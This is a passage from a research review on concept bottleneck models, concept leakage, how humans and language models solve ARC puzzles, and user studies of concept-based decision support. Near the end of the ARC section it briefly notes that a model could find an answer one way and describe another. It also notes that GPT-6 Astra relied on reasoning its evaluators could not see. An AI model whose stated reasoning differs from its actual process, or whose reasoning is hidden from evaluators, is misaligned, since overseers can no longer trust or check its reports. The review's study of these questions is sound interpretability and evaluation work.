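It isn't always obvious which tasks will be enough. In the example with two sums, Marconato and colleagues state that adding the products, 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 2 = 6, leaves the intended digits as the only solution. But a network that swapped 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 would still get both sums and both products right. It would fail only if it also had to identify the larger digit in each pair. Each extra task also needs its own labels.

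Designers can sometimes add a rule instead. If they specify that red and green lights can't both be on, the model can no longer report a red light when a pedestrian crosses on a green light. Adding a rule requires no concept labels, but it does require training images of such scenes and someone who knows which rule is missing. This approach can't help with addition, because the rules of addition are already complete.

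Reconstruction requires the model to recreate its input from the concepts. A model that labels both 2 and 5 as 4 can't do this, because the label doesn't show which digit to draw, but a model that gives each digit its own wrong name still can. Reconstruction also needs an extra network and is difficult with street scenes, where the model would have to separate each pedestrian from the background.

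Prototypes need only a few labelled examples of each concept. If the embeddings of different concepts form separate clusters, one labelled example of each concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling every example. If the clusters overlap, it may be impossible to find representative examples.

Marconato and colleagues compare ten remedies for shortcuts. Four of them, including concept labels and prototypes, left at least one shortcut in the driving task, and there are no results for the other six.

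A method called bears can also show users which of a model's concepts are doubtful. It trains 5 to 10 networks to solve the task using different concepts, then averages their estimates. The networks should give similar estimates for green lights but different ones for pedestrians and red lights, so the averages for those two will be less certain. People can then label those concepts first. The method doesn't remove the shortcut, and it requires training several networks. A newer method uses a single diffusion model instead.

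Ordinary systems are often confident about wrong concepts, partly because many estimate each concept independently. Suppose a pedestrian is on the road and the model gives equal probability to "pedestrian only", "red light only" and "both". Each concept then has a probability of 2/3. If the model treats them as independent, it also gives a probability of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 to "neither", which leads to the wrong action. Training penalizes this, which pushes the model towards certainty even when it has no basis for choosing among the three possibilities.

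There can be even more shortcuts when a model also has to learn the rule, as most concept bottleneck models do. Without concept labels, a network could activate "pedestrian" only when the road is empty and then learn to stop when "pedestrian" is inactive, so that the two mistakes cancel out. Concept labels would prevent this error, but a model can predict its concepts accurately and still learn the wrong rule.

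### Extra information in a concept's value

Concept leakage can occur even when a concept passes the usual tests. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls it the most fundamental drawback of training models on labelled concepts.

Suppose a model has to distinguish song sparrows from savannah sparrows, which both have striped chests. It gives "striped chest" a value of 0.8 for every song sparrow and 0.9 for every savannah sparrow. If any value above 0.5 counts as "yes", the model is right about the stripes every time. But the part of the model that predicts the species can use the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 to identify the bird, and that difference has nothing to do with whether the chest is striped.

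A birdwatcher who sees stripes on a song sparrow might raise the model's value for stripes from 0.8 to 1, which would make the model more likely to answer "savannah sparrow". *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can reduce accuracy in models with leakage. Leakage may explain why correcting the concepts made the grades slightly worse in one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, which was trained with very little weight on concept accuracy.

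Researchers recognized the problem soon after Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) credits two 2021 papers, by Margeloiu and colleagues and by Mahinpei and colleagues, with pointing out that leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct. According to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), researchers also found in 2021 that a model can predict a concept accurately even when it relies on features other than the concept's own.

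Current measures compare the information in a predicted concept ĉ with the information in the true concept c. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the formula for concept-task leakage as

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y))

I is the information that the concept gives about the answer y, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. If the two sparrows are equally common, H(y) is 1 bit. Knowing that the chest is striped gives 0 bits of information about the species, while the model's value for this concept gives 1 bit. The score is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum, even though the concept is 100% accurate.

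A related score, inter-concept leakage, measures how much more information two predicted concepts contain about each other than the true concepts do. For example, the score would rise if the model's value for "reddish cap" also depended on whether it had detected stripes.

Skirzyński and colleagues measured concept-task leakage in four designs. It was 0.05 for an ordinary concept bottleneck, 0.10 for a concept embedding model, 0.11 for a probabilistic model and 0.002 for an energy-based model. The energy-based model scored this low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low score doesn't show that the concepts explain the answer. Each result comes from a single training run.

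*CBM-Bench* (2026) adds a measure of purity, which is high when each true concept matches one predicted concept much better than any other. This measure compares information, not names, so a model that exactly swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" could still score high.

Researchers can also test for leakage by measuring accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts among the training images so that they no longer match. A model that still predicts the answers well must be getting information some other way. Another test replaces the model's own concept values with the true ones and checks whether accuracy drops. A label-free bottleneck, which takes its concept scores from CLIP, leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

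The simplest remedy is to round each concept to yes or no before predicting the answer. Both sparrows would then have a value of 1, and the predictor could no longer tell them apart. But rounding discards genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present, and information can still leak if the model's mistakes depend on the species. Other designers add unnamed concepts, on the theory that leakage occurs because the named ones can't hold enough useful information, but people then have to interpret a model that relies partly on concepts without names.

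### When a concept is missing from the list

A list of concepts can also cause problems by leaving one out. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every location by its distance from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, moving towards one pole means moving away from the other. But distances along a sphere shrink as the sphere gets smaller, so a traveller who goes underground can get closer to both poles at once. This makes no sense to someone who lacks the concept of depth.

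Concept frustration occurs when a hidden concept conflicts with the relation between two listed ones. Let Z be the similarity between the two listed concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to the hidden one. The three are frustrated if Z and S₁ × S₂ have opposite signs. Suppose the listed concepts are the distances to the poles, with a similarity of −0.6, and the hidden concept is depth, with similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 to them. The product S₁ × S₂ is +0.2, so the relation through depth is positive while the direct one is negative, and the amount of frustration is 0.2.

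The researchers find candidates for the hidden concept with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal numbers into unnamed features. They also train an ordinary classifier on the same task. When they calculate similarities, they give more weight to directions that strongly affect this classifier's answer in uncertain cases. Without this weighting, their measure did not reliably detect frustration.

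In tests on 600 artificial datasets, concept bottleneck models were less accurate when a hidden concept conflicted with the listed ones than when it reinforced them or was unrelated. The models also predicted the listed concepts less accurately when there was a conflict. An ordinary classifier did about equally well whether the hidden concept conflicted with the listed ones or reinforced them, so the conflict had not simply made the task harder.

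A formula for the best possible accuracy in this artificial setting explains why:

accuracy = 1/2 + (1/π) · arctan √(S/N)

If the evidence available from the listed concepts is as strong as everything they can't account for, the best possible accuracy is 75%. A hidden concept that conflicts with the listed ones can cancel some of their evidence. If it left that evidence a third as strong as everything the listed concepts can't account for, the best possible accuracy would fall to 67%.

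Parisini and colleagues also tried two real tasks. In one, models had to recognize sarcastic headlines from positive and negative sentiment, and the missing concept was the sentiment's intensity. In the other, they had to distinguish gulls from terns by white upperparts and a gull-like shape, and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept reduced frustration between the other two.

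This is weak evidence that the method would help people find gaps in their own lists. Each result rests on ten training runs with overlapping data and has a p-value of 0.0488, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also chose the missing concepts because they already knew these conflicted with the others. A harder test would be to find a useful concept that nobody had thought of.

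### Showing the image parts behind a concept

In Colamonaco and colleagues' model, people can inspect what a concept's name refers to by looking at the prototypes. The model cuts an image into parts and gives each part the concepts listed for the most similar prototype. If only two prototypes are labelled "red", then "red" in this model means "looks most like one of these two pictures".

The design has safeguards against hidden information. The model calculates each prototype's embedding from its picture, so the embedding can't contain anything the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it replaces every prototype with the closest real image part, which gives people something recognizable to look at. It also rounds each concept's value to yes or no.

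The model predicted concepts about as accurately as an ordinary bottleneck on bird photographs (90.0% against 89.9%), but somewhat less accurately on celebrity faces (78.5% against 81.3%). Using more prototypes can improve accuracy but gives people more pictures to check.

The pictures make some errors easy to spot, such as a 2 labelled as a 5. They are less informative about the birds, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each whole photograph as one part. A prototype for "striped chest" is a picture of an entire bird, so it doesn't show whether the network used the chest. A neural network also determines which images count as similar, possibly for reasons that people wouldn't guess from the pictures. The experiments on repairing prototypes used errors that the researchers had introduced themselves, so the results don't show how often users would find unknown errors.

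### Asking people where a concept applies

The most direct check is to ask people whether a concept applies to the images the model scores highest for it. Yang and colleagues did this with about 100 concepts that GPT-3 generated for each of 11 datasets, showing annotators the ten images CLIP ranked highest for each concept. On average, the annotators thought the concept applied to only 14.1% of those images.

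The figure was 22.5% when the researchers chose concepts at random from GPT-3's suggestions. Their usual selection method tends to favour more specific descriptions, which are harder for CLIP to recognize. Compared with random selection, this method raised classification accuracy by less than one percentage point with all the training data, and by about four points with one image per class. Choosing concepts for accuracy can therefore make their names less reliable. CLIP and GPT-3 are old, so newer models may do better.

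A different check gave a much more favourable result. In *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), people looked at sets of ten images and chose the relevant concepts from a list of ten. The vision-language model MiniGPT-v2 had detected five of the concepts, and the other five were random ones it had not detected. The model had detected 82.8% of the concepts people chose.

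The two percentages measure different things. Yang and colleagues measured how often people accepted the model's strongest matches, while the MiniGPT-v2 test measured how often the model detected the concepts people chose. A model that detected everything would score 100% on the second measure, regardless of false alarms. Random concepts are also easy to reject, and guessing would give about 50%.

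Because human checks are slow, some researchers use another model as the judge. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses GPT-4o to check whether the concepts that contribute most to an answer are present in the image. *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well model judges can replace people, but on whole explanations rather than single concepts. A panel of five models matched 70.7% of people's clear preferences, compared with 50% for guessing. All three human annotators gave the same verdict on only 31.4% of the comparisons.

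A concept that is active in all the right images may still depend on the wrong feature. If every bird with a striped chest in a dataset also has a brown back, a detector for brown backs will seem to detect striped chests. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* therefore includes a test that erases the relevant part of the image and measures how much the concept's score changes. If the score for "striped chest" stays the same after the chest is erased, the model was using something else.

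## Whether machines solve abstract problems by the rules people use

A machine could have the same concepts as people and still combine them by rules that no person would think of. Researchers often study this with the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of 1,000 puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has its own rule, so solvers can't learn them in advance. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire early, such as what counts as an object and how to compare small numbers.

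A correct answer to one puzzle is weak evidence that the solver understands the concept being tested. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) point out that a solver could get a counting puzzle right without counting. They therefore wrote 160 easier puzzles, ten for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", "same and different" and "centre". Each puzzle has three test grids, for a total of 480. A shortcut might work for one or two puzzles about a concept, but it is unlikely to work for all ten.

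### A right answer from the wrong rule

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured squares and the answer is a single square. One participant explained the rule as choosing the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from 2025, got the answer right with a different rule.

Language models usually receive the grids as digits, with 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and 4 for yellow. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and take the second smallest of them, or the only one if there is just one. The table applies both rules to invented rows.

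| Row | Digits | Middle colour | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | Red | Red |
| Example: blue, blue, yellow, blue, blue | 1 1 4 1 1 | Yellow | Yellow |
| Test: red, green, yellow | 2 3 4 | Green | Green |
| Another row: green, blue, red | 3 1 2 | Blue | Red |

The rules give the same answers on both examples and on the test, so a grader who checks only the answer can't tell them apart. They differ on the last row. Claude's rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of digits for the colours. If the designers had used 1 for red and 2 for blue, the rule would have failed on the first example, even though the middle colour would have been the same.

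Scores are now a poor guide to any remaining difference between people and machines, so researchers have to look at more than scores to find out whether models use the same rules as people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that people got 91% of ConceptARC's test grids right, compared with 52% for the best program from an ARC competition and 25% for the language model GPT-4. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed several language models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the current name for the original ARC. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried ARC-AGI-1's private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

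### The rules that models state

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three reasoning models to solve the ConceptARC puzzles and state each rule in words. They compared the results with unpublished data from Moskvichev and colleagues' participants, who had also explained their rules.

The researchers sorted the rules into three groups. An intended rule used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, an unintended rule fitted the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule did not fit them. In one puzzle, a participant and Claude both stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the shapes by size, used the colour digits to break ties and removed the first two. Because this rule fitted the examples, the researchers classed it as unintended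 rather than incorrect, although it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. OpenAI's o3 removed all the smallest shapes, which did not fit every example.

Such judgements are partly subjective, but they were fairly consistent. Four members of the team independently classified the same 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed 84.8% of the time on average. A model's answer also followed from its stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team checked. The stated rules are therefore useful evidence of how a model solves a problem, though it could still find the answer one way and describe another.

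The table shows the results when the models could also write and run Python code. Models and people had one attempt at each test grid.

| Solver | Correct answers from digits | Correct answers from images | Intended rules from images | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | about 27% (digits) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | about 27% (digits) |
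| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | about 19% (digits) |
| People | – | 73.0% | – | about 7% (images) |

When o3 was given the puzzles as digits, it was slightly more accurate than people, but it was about four times as likely to reach a correct answer without the intended rule. Its accuracy therefore overstates how often it solved the puzzles with that rule.

When the puzzles were given as images, accuracy understates how well the models found the rules, because all three stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often got the size of the grid wrong, and o3's accuracy fell to 5.6% when it couldn't run code, which it often used to analyse the image. Much of the difficulty was therefore in reading the image or producing the grid.

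The comparison with people is less certain than it appears in the table. For about 19% of people's correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise from 7% to 26%, about the same as for o3. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than it looks. There are also no human rules for incorrect answers.

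People saw colours, while the models in this comparison read digits. Someone given digits might also start sorting them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that they were challenging the assumption that high scores on the digit version prove human-like abstraction. Their reply is fair, but it leaves open whether models and people would use different rules if they had the same information.

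People's rules also mentioned objects, shapes and lines more often than the models' rules, which more often mentioned cells, rows and values. But the models didn't have one fixed strategy per puzzle. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, all three of its rules for a grid fell into the same group in only 54–56% of cases.

### Using the same rule in different ways

A person who has worked out a rule can usually do more with it than solve the next grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this ability on newer models with 400 ARC puzzles. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things in separate conversations:

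- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it
- invent a new pair that follows it
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary test grids right. Gemini passed all five of the other tests on 58% of the puzzles, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. On 50 puzzles the researchers wrote for the study, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

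Part of this drop occurs simply because more tests give a solver more chances to fail. A solver with an 85% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would pass all five only 44% of the time. To separate this effect from a real weakness, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% of trials with the same test repeated five times. Using the rule in different ways therefore caused some extra failures, but most of the failures would also have appeared if the same test had been repeated.

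The study also reports that models contradict themselves. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. A low figure is almost guaranteed, because a wrong answer can hardly agree with a correct program. The finding does show that a model can state a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. People do this too, since many of the human errors that Moskvichev and colleagues examined were careless slips or near misses by someone who had clearly understood the concept.

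No group of ordinary participants took the five tests, so the results can't show whether people would do better. The models also ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and several newer generations have since been released.

### How models group 1,600 new puzzles

ConceptARC has only ten puzzles per concept, and all of them have been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen them in training. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new puzzles from three parts. The layout describes the scene, such as a yellow rectangle among red dots. The selector picks out what will change, such as everything inside the rectangle, and the action changes it, such as by colouring it green. If the selector instead picks out everything above an object, the puzzle is about "above and below".

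The researchers made 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts and checked every one by hand. Each puzzle had three examples and ten test grids. Someone who had not been told which concept each puzzle was for identified the concept in 96.75% of cases. The researchers then ran eight reasoning models with public weights on the puzzles.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well on "centre" (83%) and "above and below" (73%), but poorly on "order" (40%), "same and different" (36%) and "count" (33%). It solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles and all ten in only 23%.

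Those last two figures suggest that the model often found a rule that worked for some grids and not others. But a model with an independent 63.5% chance on every grid would solve all ten in only about 1% of puzzles, so this one evidently found a reliable rule for some puzzles. Faulty puzzles can't explain most of the failures, because at least one model solved all ten grids in 69% of the puzzles. The strongest commercial models might do better, but the researchers tested only open ones so that others could reproduce the results. They give no human scores for the new puzzles.

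They then took Qwen3.5-27B's internal vector for each puzzle, just after it had read the third example, and checked whether puzzles with something in common had similar vectors. If the starting puzzle recolours objects, the score is the chance that its vector is closer to that of another recolouring puzzle than to that of, say, a puzzle that moves objects. A score of 50% would mean that the action makes no difference.

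| What the puzzles have in common | Score at the layer where actions matter most |
|---|---|
| Action, such as recolouring or moving | 73.4% |
| Concept, such as "inside and outside" | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked similar, the score for actions fell by less than two points, to 71.6%, so visual similarity probably explains little of that score. The model seems to organize puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the concepts the benchmark's designers had in mind.

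The model may still have the concept "inside". The score for concepts was well above 50%, although eight of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "move to boundary", are kinds of action, which may have raised the score. A much smaller network that the researchers trained from scratch also grouped puzzles mainly by action. But within a group of puzzles about extending an object's edges, it separated those that changed objects inside a region from those that changed objects outside it.

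It is also unclear whether people would group the puzzles differently. "Recolour" is as much a human concept as "inside", and someone sorting these puzzles might well put all the recolouring ones together, which would be easy to test. Mondorf and colleagues also caution that they can't say whether the model uses these groups to find its answers, because they did not change any of the vectors.

### Reconstructing the rule behind a mistake

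A wrong answer can reveal more than a right one about the rule someone used, because many rules lead to the right answer. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people and found that those who got a puzzle wrong often submitted the same wrong answer.

LeGris and colleagues developed a way to find rules that would produce such mistakes. They used a collection of answers from more than 1,700 people to 800 ARC puzzles, and left out blank grids, copies and answers with only one or two wrong squares, which were probably slips. For each remaining mistake, they took these steps:

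1. They started with a correct program for the puzzle, written in a simple language with 160 operations such as "rotate" and "recolour".
2. They showed the program and the wrong answer to a language model, which suggested changes to a few lines. It made 15 attempts, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines.
3. They ran each edited program and kept it only if it produced that wrong answer. In large grids, they allowed up to two squares to differ.

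In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape out red and the rest blue. The most common mistake was to colour the wrong shape red. An edited program reproduces this mistake by always picking the rightmost shape, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

The method reproduced 49% of the human mistakes. On the 400 training puzzles it reproduced 52.5%, while a search through more than 16 million single-line changes reproduced 25.8%. LeGris and colleagues think this supports the idea that people represent rules as something like programs, and that many mistakes come from a program close to the right one.

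They then applied the method to mistakes by two reasoning models, running one at three levels of effort. Because deleting unused lines can shorten any edited program, they also had the language model edit programs while aiming for the correct answer. The last column shows how much shorter the programs for mistakes were than those edited for the correct answer.

| Solver | Correct on one attempt | Mistakes reproduced | Extra shortening |
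|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% |
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% |

The shortening of the rule was measured on a larger set of puzzles for people than for the models, so the two can't be compared closely. The less accurate a model was, the more its mistakes simplified the rule.

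People and models also both settled for rules that fitted only some of the examples. About 21% of the reproduced human mistakes came from such partial rules. On the training puzzles, these rules fitted the first example or first few examples 41% of the time and the last ones 17% of the time, as if people had found a rule early and stopped checking. Partial rules were more common in the better models, but only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed the same preference for early examples. Another 1.7% of human mistakes came from rules that fitted every example and were arguably as good as the official ones.

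The most common kind of mistake for both people and models was to use the right operation with the wrong feature, such as a shape's position instead of its rarity. This accounted for 45% of the reproduced human mistakes and 64% of Qwen's.

The claim that both people and models oversimplify needs a qualification, because the method can shorten the correct rule or keep it the same length but can't produce a longer one. Gemini's rule for removing the top and bottom objects, which sorts by size and then by colour digit, is more elaborate than the intended rule. Mistakes from such rules would tend to be among the half that the method doesn't reproduce.

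### How similar the mistakes are

LeGris and colleagues tested whether human and machine mistakes differ in kind by training three classifiers to tell them apart by which operations had changed in the edited programs. Given one human and one machine mistake on the same puzzle, the classifiers ranked them correctly 65–69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 68–77% with the two weaker model settings. With the two settings that were more accurate than people, they scored 57–63%, which was not reliably better than guessing.

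The mistakes of the stronger models may therefore be more like people's. But the classifiers used only the number of operations of each type that had changed, so they could miss differences in how the operations were combined. Added arithmetic, such as doubling a number, was more common in the edited programs for machine mistakes (10–16%) than in those for human mistakes (about 5%), while people more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

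The classifiers also compared mistakes on only 56 puzzles, those that people and every model setting sometimes got wrong. Across all 400 training puzzles, people and models mostly had trouble with different ones. The rank correlation between how often people and a model solved each puzzle was only 0.30 to 0.34. Between model settings it was 0.49 to 0.82, although three of the four settings use the same model, which probably raises the top of that range. People and models therefore make fairly similar mistakes when they fail on the same puzzle, but what makes a puzzle hard for one often doesn't make it hard for the other.

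An edited program also describes the response, not the process that led to it, as LeGris and colleagues acknowledge. One of their checks involves a puzzle in which the solver has to replace single squares with three-by-three blocks of a new colour. Someone who leaves the middle square of each block in its old colour may have believed that only the surrounding squares should change, or may have forgotten to fill in the middle. Two different programs produce this same grid, and the grid doesn't show which is right.

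A typical human mistake had two matching programs, and many had more, so a match often could not identify which rule the person used. When the researchers used known programs to generate 148 mistakes, the method recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time. Even a perfect match would not show how someone came to adopt the rule. Showing that would require other evidence, such as people's eye movements or what they say while they work.

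### Do symbolic solvers make more human mistakes?

The few direct comparisons suggest that solvers that search for programs do not fail in the same ways as people, though they might be expected to if LeGris and colleagues are right that people's rules resemble programs.

Moskvichev and colleagues compared a sample of human errors with errors made by the program that won a 2020 ARC competition. The program searches for a sequence of operations, drawn from 142 hand-coded ones, that turns each example's input into its output. One puzzle required copying an object into a blue rectangle. A participant copied it correctly but deleted the original, while the program's answer showed no sign of copying. In another puzzle, a participant extended a line to the edge of the grid as required but also filled in the object it started from, while the program did not extend the line. The researchers note that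 Johnson and colleagues found the same contrast in 2021, with 95 participants and 40 puzzles.

A solver can be entirely symbolic and still make mistakes that people find hard to understand. The evidence for this is informal and comes from one old program, which its author did not design to model human thinking. Judging errors by eye may also make a machine look stranger than it is, because a few edits to a correct program can reproduce about half of current reasoning models' mistakes.

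*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a symbolic solver that takes more from psychology and contains no neural network. AlexNot looks for the program that best compresses the examples, so it favours short programs that make few errors. It finds them by evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies candidate programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the same early knowledge that Chollet had in mind, guide the search, and people can read every step.

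ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original ARC, usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle. AlexNot solved 13.3% of its public evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.5% in a competition. GPT-6.2 scores 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, though on a different selection of puzzles. Every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle was solved by at least two people without special training. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* describes another solver inspired by theories of human thinking, which solved 13.5% of the original ARC's training puzzles and 3.5% of its evaluation puzzles.

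Low accuracy doesn't rule out human-like mistakes, but the experiments Case and Danger list don't compare AlexNot's errors with people's. They cover matters such as its scores, how reliably it detects its own errors, and which parts of its design help. LeGris, Lake and Gureckis (2025) come closest to such a comparison in *A Neurosymbolic Model of Human Reasoning on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*. They suspected that people are less exact than a pure program learner, so they built a model that alternates between symbolic operations and approximate pattern completion, and tested it against human mistakes. Their abstract doesn't report how well the model's mistakes matched people's.

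It is therefore still unclear whether modern symbolic solvers make mistakes more like people's than neural solvers do, but researchers now have what they need to find out. AlexNot already produces programs with its wrong answers. Researchers could run it on the puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used, check whether it gives the same wrong answers as people, and compare the result with that of a language model. The two systems would need to be similarly accurate, because weaker models' mistakes were easier to tell from people's.

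The contrast between neural and symbolic solvers is also becoming less clear. ARC-AGI-3, the newest set, consists of small games whose rules and goals players have to discover. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize reports that the neural model invented a compact notation for its notes while playing. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two moving parts. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

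That notation resembles the symbolic models people write by hand, but it records only part of what Astra used. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its visible notes. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved reasoning ARC Prize could not see and condensed long games.

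## Whether people understand and correct concept-based systems better

Koh and colleagues simulated perfect corrections to their concept bottleneck models, and no radiologists or birdwatchers took part. Real users may overlook a wrong value, change a correct one or never use the controls, so researchers have to test the models' legibility on people.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, did this with 705 participants. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 people decided whether photographs showed a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Each person classified ten items, without finding out which answers were right, and had one of four levels of support:

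- no help
- the model's answer only
- the model's answer and six concepts, each marked as detected or not detected
- the same information, plus the ability to switch any concept on or off and see whether the model's answer changed

The researchers chose tasks that differ in whether the label or the concepts are harder to judge. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but they may disagree about whether one has an "operational tone", one of the concepts. With the sparrows, anyone can see a concept such as a white throat, though few people can tell the birds apart.

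Each participant saw eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong, so a person who always copied the model would have scored 80%.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and adjustable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of help than with none, but the three kinds did not differ significantly. With sparrows, only the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the unaided group. Those groups were not significantly ahead of the people who saw only the model's answer, so neither set of averages shows that concepts add much to that answer. The best groups were only three points ahead of someone who copied the model every time.

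Seeing a model's concepts should help people mainly when the model is wrong. If the model's concepts include "time pressure" for an email that mentions no deadline, the reader has a reason to doubt its answer. On the emails the model got wrong, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is the study's best evidence for legibility, although the p-value of 0.047 is only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

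The sparrow study did not repeat the result. On the photographs that the model got wrong, people with adjustable concepts were right 60% of the time. The published averages imply about 69% for people with no help, 55% for those who saw only the answer and 50% for those who saw fixed concepts. (For the unaided group, 0.8 × 74% + 0.2 × 69% = 73%. Rounding could shift each estimate by four or five points.) None of these differences was significant, and there was no sign that seeing concepts protected people from the model's mistakes. People who saw concepts did well overall because they were right about 90% of the time when the model was right.

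### How people used the controls

The table shows what people did when they could adjust the concepts.

| | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong concept values that people changed | 22% | 33% |
| Right concept values that people changed | 9% | 5% |
| Accuracy on items where they changed something | 82% | 88% |
| Accuracy on the other items | 83% | 79% |
| People who never changed anything | 36% | 35% |

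People mostly intervened on values that were wrong, especially with the more visible sparrow concepts, but they left at least two-thirds of the wrong values uncorrected. A simulation that corrects every wrong value therefore greatly overstates how many these users would correct.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a sparrow concept, the accuracy of the group with adjustable concepts rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% accuracy of people who saw only the answer. But this excluded the least active third of one group and nobody from the other. The researchers reply that motivation can't fully explain the gain, because excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email task. Effort may matter more in an unfamiliar task, though. They could settle this by requiring everyone to check all six concepts before answering.

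The researchers also excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited for the sparrow study, 196 of them for failing attention checks. Of the people who failed, 130 were in the group with no help and only nine were in the group with adjustable concepts. The people left in the unaided group may have been unusually attentive, in which case the true benefit of the model's help would be larger than it looks. To fill the depleted groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results for those 400 were the same.

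Neither study found a significant difference in overall trust among the groups that had help, but people who had changed concepts gave lower ratings to one of eight statements, that the system could do the task better than a novice. For sparrows, their median rating was 4 out of 7, compared with 5 among people who saw only the answer. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad when a model is wrong a fifth of the time. Ideally, people would trust it less in the cases where it is wrong, but a questionnaire at the end can't measure whether they do. Adjustable concepts made people more confident about sparrows than they were with no help, but confidence about emails was much the same in every group.

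Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when people find the task hard, can recognize the concepts easily and actively use the controls. This is plausible, but the email and sparrow tasks differed both in how familiar they were and in how clear their concepts were, so the experiments can't separate these two effects. A third study with an unfamiliar task and vague concepts would help.

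### Doctors and card players

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, worked with 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease. Each doctor decided whether each of ten images showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right about seven. It listed 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for each.

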